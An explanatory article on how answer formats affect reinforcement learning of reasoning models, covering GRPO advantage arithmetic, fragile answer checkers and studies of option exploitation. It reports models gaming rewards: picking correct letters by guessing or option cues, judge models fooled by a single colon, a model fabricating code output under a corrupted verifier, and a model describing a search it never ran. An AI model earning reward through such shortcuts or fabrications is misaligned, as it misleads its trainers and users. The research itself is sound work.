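# Multiple-choice and free-form questions in reinforcement learning for reasoning models

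## What are answer formats, and how does reinforcement learning use them?

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they give a final answer. Developers build much of this ability with reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. The task is usually a question from mathematics, science, medicine or another field with answer keys, so a computer can score the attempts.

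Such questions come in different answer formats. A multiple-choice question lists options and asks for one of them. A free-form question gives no options, so the model has to produce the number, expression, phrase or longer text itself. The format determines what the scoring program compares with the answer key, and so what earns a score.

Take a word problem. A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 45 rolls. The baker made 6 × 12 = 72 rolls, so 72 − 45 = 27 remain. An examiner could ask for that result in at least four ways:

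| Format | What follows the story | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Four options | How many rolls are left? A. 117, B. 72, C. 27, D. 33 | C |
| True/false | True or false: 27 rolls are left. | True |
| Numeric | How many rolls are left? Give a number. | 27 |
| Short text | In a few words, what does the baker have left? | twenty-seven rolls |

In the four-option version, the story and the question after it form the stem. C is the correct option, which exam writers also call the key, and the other three options are distractors. Each distractor is the result of a particular mistake. Adding the 45 instead of subtracting it gives 117, forgetting the sale gives 72, and subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column gives 33. Distractors that students will pick are hard to write. In *Reducing the Number of Distractors in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Sunsundegui, Llorente-Ortega and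 colleagues (2026) examined 198 questions from second-year medical exams at the University of Navarra and found that 72% had at least one distractor that fewer than 5% of the students picked. A true/false question is a multiple-choice question with only one distractor.

### One step of training

The training method behind most open reasoning models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for turning a raw language model into a usable assistant. Earlier methods scored responses with a second model that had learned to predict human preferences. RLVR puts an automatic check in its place. One step on the baker question, in its numeric form, goes like this:

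1. The policy answers the question several times. "Policy" is the usual name for the model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Each sampled response is a rollout, made up of a reasoning chain and a final answer, and the rollouts for one question form a group. The policy draws its words at random according to their probabilities, so the rollouts differ.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each rollout, often by looking for a marker such as "Final answer".
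3. A verifier, which may be a program or another model, compares the extracted answer with the reference answer, 27.
4. Each rollout that passes receives a reward of 1, and each of the others receives 0.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that rewarded rollouts become more probable and unrewarded ones less so.

The step then repeats with new questions and a slightly different policy. The basic recipe does not grade the reasoning chain. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems like the baker's, *Tulu 3* checked only whether the last number in the response matched the key. After pilot runs, its developers set the reward for a correct answer at 10 rather than 1. Accuracy on the GSM8K test rose from 84.3% to 87.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The 70-billion-parameter model, already at 93.5%, did not improve.

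A reward of 1 or 0 is cruder than the marking in many human exams. In the Navarra exams, a wrong answer to a four-option question lost a third of a point, so random guessing gained nothing on average. The usual RLVR reward is 0 for both a wrong answer and a blank.

### How GRPO turns rewards into an update

Step 5 needs a rule for how hard to push each rollout up or down. Most experiments on answer formats use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The older algorithm PPO, which *Tulu 3* used, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and uses the average reward of the group as its expectation. The advantage of a rollout measures how far it beat that average:

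advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the policy produces eight rollouts for the baker question, and three of them end in 27. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484 ≈ −0.77. The positive and negative advantages cancel, since 3 × 1.29 and 5 × 0.77 are both about 3.87, and *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that this happens in every group.

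GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in it. The update therefore makes the full text of the three correct rollouts more likely, including the reasoning, and the full text of the five wrong ones less likely. To limit the change, GRPO caps the credit for moving a token's probability too far in one update and penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself.

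For right-or-wrong rewards, *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler formula. The advantage of a correct rollout is the square root of the number of wrong rollouts divided by the number of correct ones, here √(5/3) ≈ 1.29. The advantage of a wrong rollout is the negative reciprocal, −√(3/5) ≈ −0.77. The formula depends only on these two counts, so a careful derivation and a lucky guess in the same group have the same advantage.

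Implementations differ in the divisor they use. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, uses the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by seven instead of eight and turns the two values into about +1.21 and −0.72. Some versions skip the division by the standard deviation, which leaves +0.625 and −0.375. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) skips it because it magnifies rare successes. A single correct rollout in a group of eight has an advantage of about 2.65 with the division and 0.875 without it.

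### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight rollouts end in 27, every reward equals the mean of 1 and the standard deviation is zero, so implementations set every advantage to zero. The same happens when all eight are wrong, except that the mean is 0. Either way, the computer has generated eight chains of reasoning, but the question contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update.

It is common for every attempt in a group to get the same result. Koyluoglu had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, attempt 37,970 mathematics problems eight times each before any training, and on 51.4% of them it was right either every time or never. If the policy solves a question with probability p, all eight attempts get the same result with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is under 1% when p is 0.5 and about 66% when p is 0.95 or 0.05.

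DAPO, a variant of GRPO, addresses this by discarding the uniform groups and sampling more until the batch is full, so it generates rollouts that it never uses. Koyluoglu's method instead predicts which questions will produce mixed rewards within a group and samples those. DAPO needed about twice as many rollouts to reach the same accuracy. Difficulty in this sense depends on both the question and the policy, and the format is part of the question. Listing options can raise p, so it can determine whether a stem produces any update.

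### Checking the answer

Each format needs its own kind of verifier. The simplest is for four-option questions, where the program compares the chosen letter with the letter in the key. True/false questions work the same way. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, define the reward as 1 if the selected option is correct and 0 otherwise. Sound reasoning can still go unrewarded, which they attribute mostly to formatting errors and failures to follow instructions.

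A numeric answer is harder to check than it looks because the same value can be written in different ways. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on verifier errors, give the example of "1/2" and "0.5", which a program that compares characters may treat as different answers. Better checkers remove formatting, convert what they can into numbers, and use algebra software to test whether two expressions are equivalent.

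Answer checkers are still fragile. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote correct answers without changing their mathematical meaning and tested four widely used checkers on them. The most lenient accepted 95.2% of the rewrites and the strictest 53.8%. Difficult algebra seldom caused the failures. With one popular library's default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of them, and an expression that passed could fail when followed by a full stop. One checker also accepted wrong answers, such as 10,001 when the answer was 10,000, because it allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand.

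Rule-based checkers reject correct answers more often than they accept wrong ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three of these checkers on responses from a strong open model and found that more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. But on a harder dataset, they accepted only 78% of the correct answers. A policy in training would have received a reward of 0 for the other correct answers.

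Short text answers are harder still to check. Exact string match accepts an answer only if it is identical to the key, so it would reject "27 unsold rolls" if the key were "twenty-seven rolls". It suits short names and fixed phrases, and *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses it for HotPotQA, a set of trivia-style questions. For several other datasets, the same paper uses a language model as a judge, which reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, but not the reasoning, and replies yes or no. Some systems chain several checks. The verifier in *Omni-R1* (2026) tries a numeric comparison first, then a symbolic one, then a cautious text match, with special handling for multiple-choice labels.

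A judge model accepts paraphrased answers, and *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found in training runs that a strong judge matters most when answers are hard to verify by rule. But judge models also make errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the judge model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Other work in their survey got judge models to approve a response that consisted of a single colon. Error rates vary widely between judges, so these figures do not represent all of them. Still, switching a dataset from letter answers to free text adds a grading problem that letters did not have.

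### Why multiple-choice data is attractive

Multiple-choice questions are useful for training because they are easy to grade and because some fields already have a supply of them. Mathematics has many problems with short numeric answers. Medicine, law and much of science have fewer, but they have multiple-choice exams. Sunsundegui and colleagues write that medical schools rely on multiple choice because it covers the curriculum broadly and is simple to grade in large classes. Those qualities also suit automated training. The exams already have answer keys, and specialists have often written the wrong options.

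In *NEMOTRON-CROSSTHINK*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) aimed to extend RLVR beyond mathematics into fields such as law, physics and the social sciences. They gathered 588,645 questions, about half of them multiple choice. These included 99,842 from the training portion of MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in dozens of subjects, and 192,930 synthetic questions, most of them written by language models by topic and difficulty or from textbook passages. They kept a multiple-choice question if its options included the correct answer. For free-form questions outside mathematics, they kept only those with reference answers of ten words or fewer, because a rule-based reward handles longer ones badly. This limit would exclude a free-form question that calls for an explanation of a legal doctrine, but not a four-option question about the same doctrine.

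Some groups train on multiple-choice questions unchanged. Guo and colleagues point to AlphaMed, a medical model whose developers applied RLVR directly to medical multiple-choice questions and reported gains. Other groups rewrite the questions without options or discard them, because a model can pick the right letter after faulty reasoning and receive what Guo and colleagues call a spurious reward. Justifying either choice requires knowing whether a model rewarded on multiple-choice data learns the subject or ways of choosing among options, and whether what it learns still helps when the options are removed.

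## How can a model earn reward on a multiple-choice question without solving it?

On a multiple-choice question, the reward depends on a single letter, which a model can get right without solving the problem. It can guess, eliminate weak distractors, work backwards from the options, or use the options' wording and order. These methods differ a lot in how reliably they earn reward, which largely determines how much training reinforces them.

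### Four routes to the right letter

A model can earn reward by guessing at random, without using anything in the question. With the baker's options of 117, 72, 27 and 33, a policy that picks a letter at random is right a quarter of the time. Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) put the chance of a correct guess at 25% to 50% for closed formats. For that reason, they removed multiple-choice, true/false and yes/no questions in their original form from *Big-Math*, a collection of more than 250,000 math problems for reinforcement learning.

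Elimination means rejecting the wrong options and choosing what is left. Suppose the baker's options were −18, 12.5, 27 and 500. The number of rolls left can't be negative, the baker sells whole rolls, and six trays of 12 make far fewer than 500. That leaves 27, without any subtraction. *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) describes this as a method people commonly use. *Self-Adapting Group of Experts for Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) includes it in the instructions for a specialist model, the "MultipleChoiceStrategist", which should reject options by sign, units, magnitude, parity or the constraints of the problem. Elimination can also be partial. With the original options, a model that works out that the baker made 72 rolls and sold some can reject 72 and 117, then guess between 27 and 33 with a 50% chance of being right.

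A model can work backwards by plugging the options into the question. For example, a question might ask for the solution to x³ + x = 30 and offer the options 2, 3, 4 and 5. Solving the cubic takes some algebra, but checking that 27 + 3 = 30 takes almost none. The strategist's instructions also recommend this, and *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) mentions "plug-and-chug" tactics among the ways models gain from seeing options. Better distractors do little to prevent working backwards, because a wrong value fails the check however plausible it looks.

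The last route is to guess from cues in the options. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave models the options without the question. One model chose 1.5 from a list of numbers because it was the "messiest". Given a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, another chose the engine because the rest belonged in a kitchen. The hidden question was which would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat), so the engine was correct. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle as the odd one out and was wrong. Simpler models can also use such cues. Raman and colleagues cite a decision tree that scored almost 80% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, without reading the questions.

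The position of the correct answer can also be a cue. If the correct answer were C in 40% of a dataset's questions, a policy that always answered C would earn an average reward of 0.40. Models do learn to favor certain labels during training. Guo and colleagues trained two models on two-option questions, then tested them on ten-option questions whose correct answers they had spread evenly over A to J. The models chose A and B far too often. After training on ten-option questions, their choices were close to even.

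### How much of the reward is spurious?

To analyze spurious rewards, Guo and colleagues divide reasoning chains into sound and flawed ones. They model the chance that a flawed chain still ends in the correct option as

(1 − λ)s + λ/n

Here n is the number of options, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of random guessing. The remaining weight, 1 − λ, multiplies s, the chance that the model's systematic preferences lead it to the correct option despite the flawed reasoning. Weak distractors raise s because even a confused model can rule them out, while strong distractors lower it by drawing the model to a wrong answer.

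Suppose 20% of rollouts contain sound reasoning and always end in the right letter, and the other 80% are pure guesses, so λ = 1. With four options, the average reward is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.40, and half of it is spurious. Now let λ = 0.3 and s = 0.75, as might happen with weak distractors. A flawed chain then picks the correct option with probability 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.60.

| Question | Correct picks after flawed reasoning | Average reward | Spurious share |
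|---|---|---|---|
| Four options, pure guessing | 25% | 0.40 | 50% |
| Ten options, pure guessing | 10% | 0.28 | 29% |
| Four options, weak distractors | 60% | 0.68 | 71% |
| Ten options, equally weak distractors | 55.5% | 0.64 | 69% |

Going from four options to ten removes much of the spurious reward when the model is guessing but almost none when the distractors are weak, because n appears only in the formula's guessing term. The last row assumes that the six extra distractors are as easy to reject as the first three, which would have to be checked for any real dataset. Guo and colleagues measured spurious rewards and found that both more options and stronger distractors reduced them.

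Guessing also inflates a question's measured pass rate, which builders such as Albalak and colleagues use to estimate difficulty. In the first row, a question that the model actually solves 20% of the time has a measured pass rate of 40%.

The formula assumes that reasoning is either sound or flawed, but real chains of reasoning are often hard to classify. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts the flawed solutions with correct answers from one small model into several types. In one, the model tests a few cases and assumes the general rule, which happens to be true. In another, it computes x = −5 when x is 5, but the question asks only for the absolute value. The most blatant type is the "miracle step", in which a muddled derivation suddenly produces the right number. A strict grader would fail all of these, while a lenient one might accept the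 guess at a general rule. These errors don't require a list of options, so free-form questions produce spurious rewards too.

The formula also has no obvious place for working backwards from an answer choice. Substituting 3 into the equation is correct mathematics, so a grader might call the chain sound. But a grader who wanted a derivation from the equation itself would call it flawed, and s would be close to 1.

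### What does a group of eight look like when the model knows nothing?

A group of answers produces an update only if it contains both right and wrong answers. If a model guesses at random eight times, and each guess is independently right with probability p, the chance that the group contains both is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

| Question | Chance that a guess is right | Mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | 1 in 2 | 99.2% |
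| Four options | 1 in 4 | 90.0% |
| Ten options | 1 in 10 | 57.0% |
| Free-form, answer known to be a whole number from −10 to 10 | 1 in 21 | 32.3% |
| Free-form, wide range of answers | 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% |

On a four-option question far beyond its ability, the model receives an update nine times out of ten, based entirely on lucky guesses. On a free-form question with a wide range of possible answers, every answer in the group is almost always wrong, so the reward has no effect on the policy.

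The table includes a row for small whole numbers because free-form answers are often easier to guess than they look. Wang and colleagues sorted the answers in MATH, a set of about 7,500 competition problems, and found that 24% were whole numbers between −10 and 10. In all, 56% had a short numeric or categorical form that made guessing feasible. Always answering "2" would be right on 2.7% of the problems, and the ten most common answers cover about a fifth of them.

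Assuming independent guesses overstates how often groups are mixed, because a model that cannot solve a question rarely picks each option equally often. Suppose it picks one of four options 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, and its preferred option is unrelated to the correct one. When the preferred option is correct, 94% of groups are mixed. When it is wrong, which happens three times as often, only 57% are. The overall share of mixed groups falls from 90% to 66%. Gupta and Joshi report related evidence from answer checkers, whose errors had a correlation of 0.53 across eight rollouts for the same question, though shared difficulty may explain part of that correlation.

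### Why is guessing mostly noise while elimination is a bias?

Equal advantages for lucky guesses and careful derivations might suggest that GRPO teaches both equally well. On average it doesn't. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove that sound chains have a positive expected advantage and flawed chains a negative one, provided that sound chains reach the right answer more often. Let α and β be the success rates of sound and flawed chains, p the share of chains that are sound, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. For large groups with mixed rewards, the expected advantages approach

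sound chain: (1 − p)(α − β) ÷ σ

flawed chain: −p(α − β) ÷ σ

In the four-option guessing example, p = 0.2, α = 1 and β = 0.25, so a sound chain has an expected advantage of +1.22 and a flawed one −0.31. Each lucky guess receives +1.22, but three guesses in four are unlucky and receive −0.82. The text before a lucky guess does not differ systematically from the text before an unlucky one, so over many questions the pushes largely cancel, and the net effect discourages guessing. If no rollout contains sound reasoning and all guess in the same way, the expected push is zero.

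Gupta and Joshi describe a similar effect in terms of verifier errors. If the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning, a right answer after flawed steps is a false positive. Subtracting the group average removes a constant rate of false positives from the signal. The remaining signal is multiplied by J, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If sound reasoning is always rewarded, blind guessing gives J = 0.5 with two options, 0.75 with four and 0.9 with ten.

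Models can learn with much smaller values of J than these. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cover, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions (J = 0.2), against 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, so the tolerance depends on the model. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that noisy rewards mostly slow training down as long as J is positive. It adds that false positives, which include lucky guesses, often do more damage than false negatives at the same J.

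Elimination does not cancel in this way, because a model that rejects implausible options on one question can do the same on the next and usually be right again. The proof by Wen and colleagues does not rule out that training will favor it. They compare chains that turned out sound with chains that turned out flawed, but a policy commits to a method before the outcome is known, and on a hard question an honest attempt at a derivation often fails. Here is a hypothetical policy with three methods:

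| Method | Share of rollouts | Success rate | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted derivation | 30% | 50% | +0.02 |
| Elimination | 30% | 80% | +0.62 |
| Blind guess | 40% | 25% | −0.48 |

The average reward is 0.49. Training would move this policy away from guessing and strongly towards elimination, and would barely affect how often it attempts a derivation. As elimination became more common, the average reward would pass 0.50 and attempted derivations would start to receive negative advantages. On easier questions, where derivations succeed more often than elimination, training would favor derivations instead. Which strategy training favors therefore depends on the mix of questions as well as the format.

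Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and learnable errors directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, though not on multiple-choice questions. They trained two small models on decimal arithmetic with deliberately corrupted verifiers. Random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final performance. The results were worse when the verifier accepted any response that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi list a final accuracy of 85.6% with a clean verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". In the "Certainly" runs, the model put the word at the start of mostly correct reasoning. In the "python" runs, it wrote code and made up the output. The model did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time.

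To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define a pattern's conditional advantage as the average advantage that responses containing the pattern would have under a perfect verifier. Rewarding a frequent pattern whose conditional advantage is negative leads to collapse. If the conditional advantage is positive, accuracy tends to level off too early instead, because nearly every response earns reward and groups no longer contain both rewarded and unrewarded responses. Elimination probably has a positive conditional advantage, since a model that can reject three options tends to know something about the subject. By analogy, a model that learns to eliminate should stop improving rather than collapse. The analogy is loose, because adding a word works every time, while elimination works only on questions with weak enough distractors.

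The argument that guesses are harmless noise also has weaknesses. Because the answer key is fixed, every guess of C earns reward on a question whose correct answer is C. Although the push towards guessing as a habit averages out, the push towards C on that question builds up, and a model trained on the question many times could memorize the letter.

Wang and colleagues raise a different objection, based on the extra weight that GRPO gives to rare successes. Blind guessing on a four-option question produces four correct rollouts out of 16 on average. A group with only one correct rollout has therefore done worse than chance, yet that rollout receives almost four times the weight of a correct rollout in an evenly split group. The extra weight adds to the noise but does not create a bias towards guessing, because the penalties for the 15 wrong rollouts balance it.

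Extra noise can still hurt a run that visits each question only a few times. As a remedy, Wang and colleagues give every correct rollout the same weight, regardless of how the rest of its group did. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters trained this way scored 71.9% on SAT-Math and 35.4% on AQuA, two multiple-choice tests, compared with 65.6% and 29.5% with ordinary GRPO. It did worse on the free-form MATH-500, scoring 53.6% compared with 56.6%. The training questions were free-form MATH problems, so these results provide little evidence about how lucky guesses affect multiple-choice training.

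### Is elimination a fault at all?

Rejecting an option often takes knowledge. One model in the study by Balepur and colleagues discarded several food chains because spiders eat insects rather than grass, and rabbits eat plants rather than mice, which is the biology the question was testing. The researchers compare such strategies to the informed guesses of students with partial knowledge, and they argue that answering correctly without seeing the question does not always mean there is a defect in the model or the data.

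Some scoring schemes explicitly reward elimination. A prompt in *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) offers a model one point for each wrong option it eliminates, but nothing if it eliminates the correct one. On a four-option question, a model that can confidently rule out two wrong options earns two of the three possible points. Under ordinary scoring, it would have to guess between the remaining two, with an even chance of earning one point or zero. A model can still earn points by luck under the elimination scheme. If it eliminates two options at random, it keeps the correct one half the time, so it earns one point on average.

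Elimination can even be a valid proof, because if exactly one of four options is correct and three are demonstrably wrong, the fourth must be correct. But the proof relies on the correct answer being on the list, and a free-form question has no list. The facts about spiders and rabbits are still useful there, but neither eliminating options nor substituting 3 into a cubic equation gives the model practice in coming up with an answer.

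During training, a model receives the same reward for making the food-chain argument as for choosing the "messiest" number. How much this matters depends on the intended use. Elimination can be enough for a model that will only assign documents to a fixed set of categories, but a model that has to suggest a diagnosis from a patient's description needs to produce the candidates itself.

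## How much do reasoning models gain from seeing the options?

The simplest measure of how much a model gains from seeing the options is the option gap, the difference between its accuracy on the same questions with and without them. Raman and colleagues measured it for 27 models, 11 of them reasoning models, on 15 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were originally multiple-choice, such as MMLU and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. For benchmarks that were originally free-form, such as GSM8K and MATH, the team used existing multiple-choice versions whose distractors were wrong answers from 60 open models.

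They varied what the models saw and when:

| What the model receives | What its accuracy measures |
|---|---|
| Question only | Ability to produce the answer |
| Question and options | The usual multiple-choice score |
| Options only | How much the options give away by themselves |
| Question first, options after the reasoning | Whether an answer reached without the options matches one of them |
| "None of the above" in place of one option | How much the model relies on the correct answer being listed |

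"None of the above" replaced the correct answer in 1/k of the questions, where k is the number of options, and replaced a random incorrect option in the rest. Always choosing it would therefore score the same as random guessing.

### Allowing for guesses

A model that sees options can guess, so some option gap is inevitable. Raman and colleagues subtract the part that guessing explains:

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

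A_MC is the accuracy with the question and options, and A_FT is the accuracy with free-text answers. Rearranging the terms makes the formula easier to read:

E = A_MC − [A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k]

The bracketed term is the score of a model that correctly answers every question it can solve without options and guesses at random on the others. E is the real model's score minus this term.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without options and 90 with four options, an option gap of 30 points. Guessing on the 40 it couldn't answer without options would account for 10 of those points, bringing its score to 70, so E is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20.

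Raman and colleagues call E "exploitation", a loaded name for a broad quantity. E includes gains from elimination, working backwards and reading cues, but also from noticing a mistake because the result isn't among the options, or learning from the options which units to use. E also rises if the grader rejects a correct free-form answer.

E also can't exceed (1 − A_FT)(k − 1)/k, because a model can't gain on questions it already answers correctly without options. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.3% without options, so its E on four-option questions could be at most 0.17. A low E for a strong model is therefore hard to interpret.

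### What did the 27 models do with the options?

Models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with options than without them, and the gap was even larger for reasoning models. Nearly every model also beat the baseline that allows for guessing. Among the reasoning models, E did not correlate with size, and the three with the highest values had fewer than 14 billion parameters. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options, so the larger ones could outscore the smaller ones only on the free-form questions, and those higher free-form scores lowered their E.

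Raman and colleagues found that choosing the nearest value explained only about 23% of the questions that reasoning models got right with options and wrong without. This is an innocent use of the options, in which a model calculates 26.8, sees 27 on the list and picks it. For two small Gemma models, which are not reasoning models, the same behavior explained more than 80% of such questions.

Seeing the options can also help a model catch its errors. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, noticed that models write longer responses when they see options. Typically a model first solves the problem as if it were free-form. If its result doesn't match any option, it tries again or goes through the options one at a time. A model that calculated that the baker had 37 rolls left would have no reason to doubt that answer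 on a free-form question, but if it saw the options 117, 72, 27 and 33, it could tell that 37 was wrong.

When non-reasoning models had to finish their reasoning before seeing the options, and then name a letter at once, their multiple-choice scores were a good proxy for their free-form scores. Most reasoning models can't be stopped from thinking again once they see the options, so Raman and colleagues separated the two steps using the Qwen3 models, which can be stopped. The Qwen3 models gained more from having the options at the start than any non-reasoning model did, even after subtracting what the models could get from the options alone.

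Reasoning models gained less from seeing the options when these included "none of the above." When they first answered freely and then chose from such a list, they scored 2 to 15 points lower than in the usual format. A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model chose "none of the above" on 58% of the questions where it was right and avoided it on 94% of the others. So the model wasn't simply drawn to the phrase, but it often chose a wrong option when the right one was missing. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that models that handle text and images sometimes correctly rejected the wrong options in their reasoning, then chose one of them anyway. The rate of mismatches between reasoning and choice rose from 18% in the normal format to 50% when "none of the above" was the right answer.

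Raman and colleagues found that a wrong choice also doesn't reliably show which mistake the model made. A model that picks 72 for the baker's rolls didn't necessarily leave out the sale.

### How much of the gap comes from grading?

Raman and colleagues graded free-form answers with rules and kept only questions whose reference answers their program could parse. Some of the rules were strict, so an answer of 3.1416 would fail if the key was 3.14. Marking such answers wrong lowers A_FT and makes options look more valuable than they are.

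Chandak and colleagues used a more forgiving grading method they call answer matching, in which a judge model compares each free-form answer with a reference answer. On difficult MATH problems, they measured how well several graders agreed with a rule-based checker, using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. A matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. Multiple-choice scoring of the same model reached 0.26, and 85% of its errors gave credit for problems that the model had failed in free form. DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it.

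Chandak and colleagues first removed questions from GPQA Diamond that people judged too vague without options or that had several right answers, which cut the data by more than half. Even with the better grader, accuracy fell by more than 20 points when the options were removed, and the best model scored 60%. Some models also changed places in the rankings. The researchers did not test whether a model could learn to give wrong answers that the grader accepts, which would matter if the grader supplied the reward in training.

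Removing options always raises the suspicion that some questions no longer make sense. Liu and colleagues avoided this by starting at the other end, with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions written for free-form answers. They had GPT-4.1 help write five distractors for each, with people involved in the process, and compared the resulting accuracy with

free-form accuracy + (1 − free-form accuracy)/6

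This is the same baseline as in E, with six options. Models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-3.3-70B scored well above it. The questions were complete without options, so missing information can't explain the gain.

The distractors may explain some of the gain. One question asked for the date on which legislators introduced a resolution against Governor Kristi Noem. Qwen2.5-72B answered February 18, 2021 without options and correctly chose February 24, 2022 with them, both times after describing a search it had not carried out. Of the six options, five were in February, five were in 2022, and the 24th was the only day that appeared twice. A reader who knew nothing about the resolution could have found the right date by combining the most common month, day and year. It is unknown whether the model did this, but distractors written as small variations on the correct answer can reveal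 it in this way.

### How much do the options give away on their own?

When Raman and colleagues hid the question, the weakest reasoning model still beat the strongest non-reasoning one. Qwen3-32B was the best, at 13 points above chance. Some models did worse than chance, usually on tests that had started out free-form. The distractors in those tests were real mistakes by other models, which may be why they looked plausible. Including "None of the above" again made the options less useful and cut the reasoning models' average lead from 12.6 points to 5.3. The reasoning models picked it 56% of the time, often because they took the task for a trick question, but it was right only 25% of the time.

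Chandak and colleagues went further and trained a model to do this. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on questions it had not trained on:

| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy without the question |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (question and image hidden) | 10% | 51% |

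MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options instead of four, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the extra ones. The fine-tuned model did slightly better on it than on MMLU, even though random guessing would score much lower. Without the fine-tuning, it scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. The fine-tuning was supervised rather than reward-based, but the result shows that the options contain a good deal of signal that other training methods could learn to use. It doesn't show that a model uses this signal when it can also read the question.

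Raman and colleagues also compared MMLU and MMLU-Pro, without fine-tuning. They rescaled the options-only scores so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, using (k × accuracy − 1)/(k − 1), where k is the number of options. For example, 32.5% with four options and 19% with ten both become 0.10. On this scale, most models scored lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, though two Mistral models scored higher. But reasoning models scored higher on MMLU-Pro than non-reasoning models did on MMLU, so adding options did not eliminate their advantage.

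A model can also score above chance on the options alone because it favors one answer letter. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's exam for judges. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without seeing the questions, apparently better than chance, but it answered A 92% of the time, and that preference alone would have given it 28.7%. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%, while its letter preferences alone would have given it only 25.0%. Ovcharov had already removed every question that a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, could reliably answer from the options, so dataset builders who filter with a weak model can't assume that a stronger one will need to see the remaining questions.

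### Is answering without the question a flaw?

One question in the Ukrainian exam asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is to carry out "minor everyday transactions", and one distractor says "various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the civil code could recognize its wording without reading the question, and the exam is partly meant to test that knowledge. GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8%, slightly below chance, without seeing the questions on Swiss law exams whose options were all combinations such as "i and iii", referring to statements in the question.

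Balepur and colleagues argue that this more charitable reading holds in general. They gave 12 models 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, SuperGPQA and ARC, which covers grade-school science. Each model answered with and without seeing the question, and with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw the question, but in only 15 when they saw just the options. Letting GPT-5 Mini reason more lengthened its traces but barely raised its options-only accuracy.

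They then read 180 options-only traces from ARC and sorted the strategies the models used. Some were shallow, such as picking the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, rejected false statements or tried to work out what the question had been. When a model guessed at the question, its guess matched the real one in 83% of the traces that reached the right answer and 9% of those that reached a wrong one. On MMLU the figures were 77% and 13%. Shallow cues predicted failure on ARC but not on MMLU.

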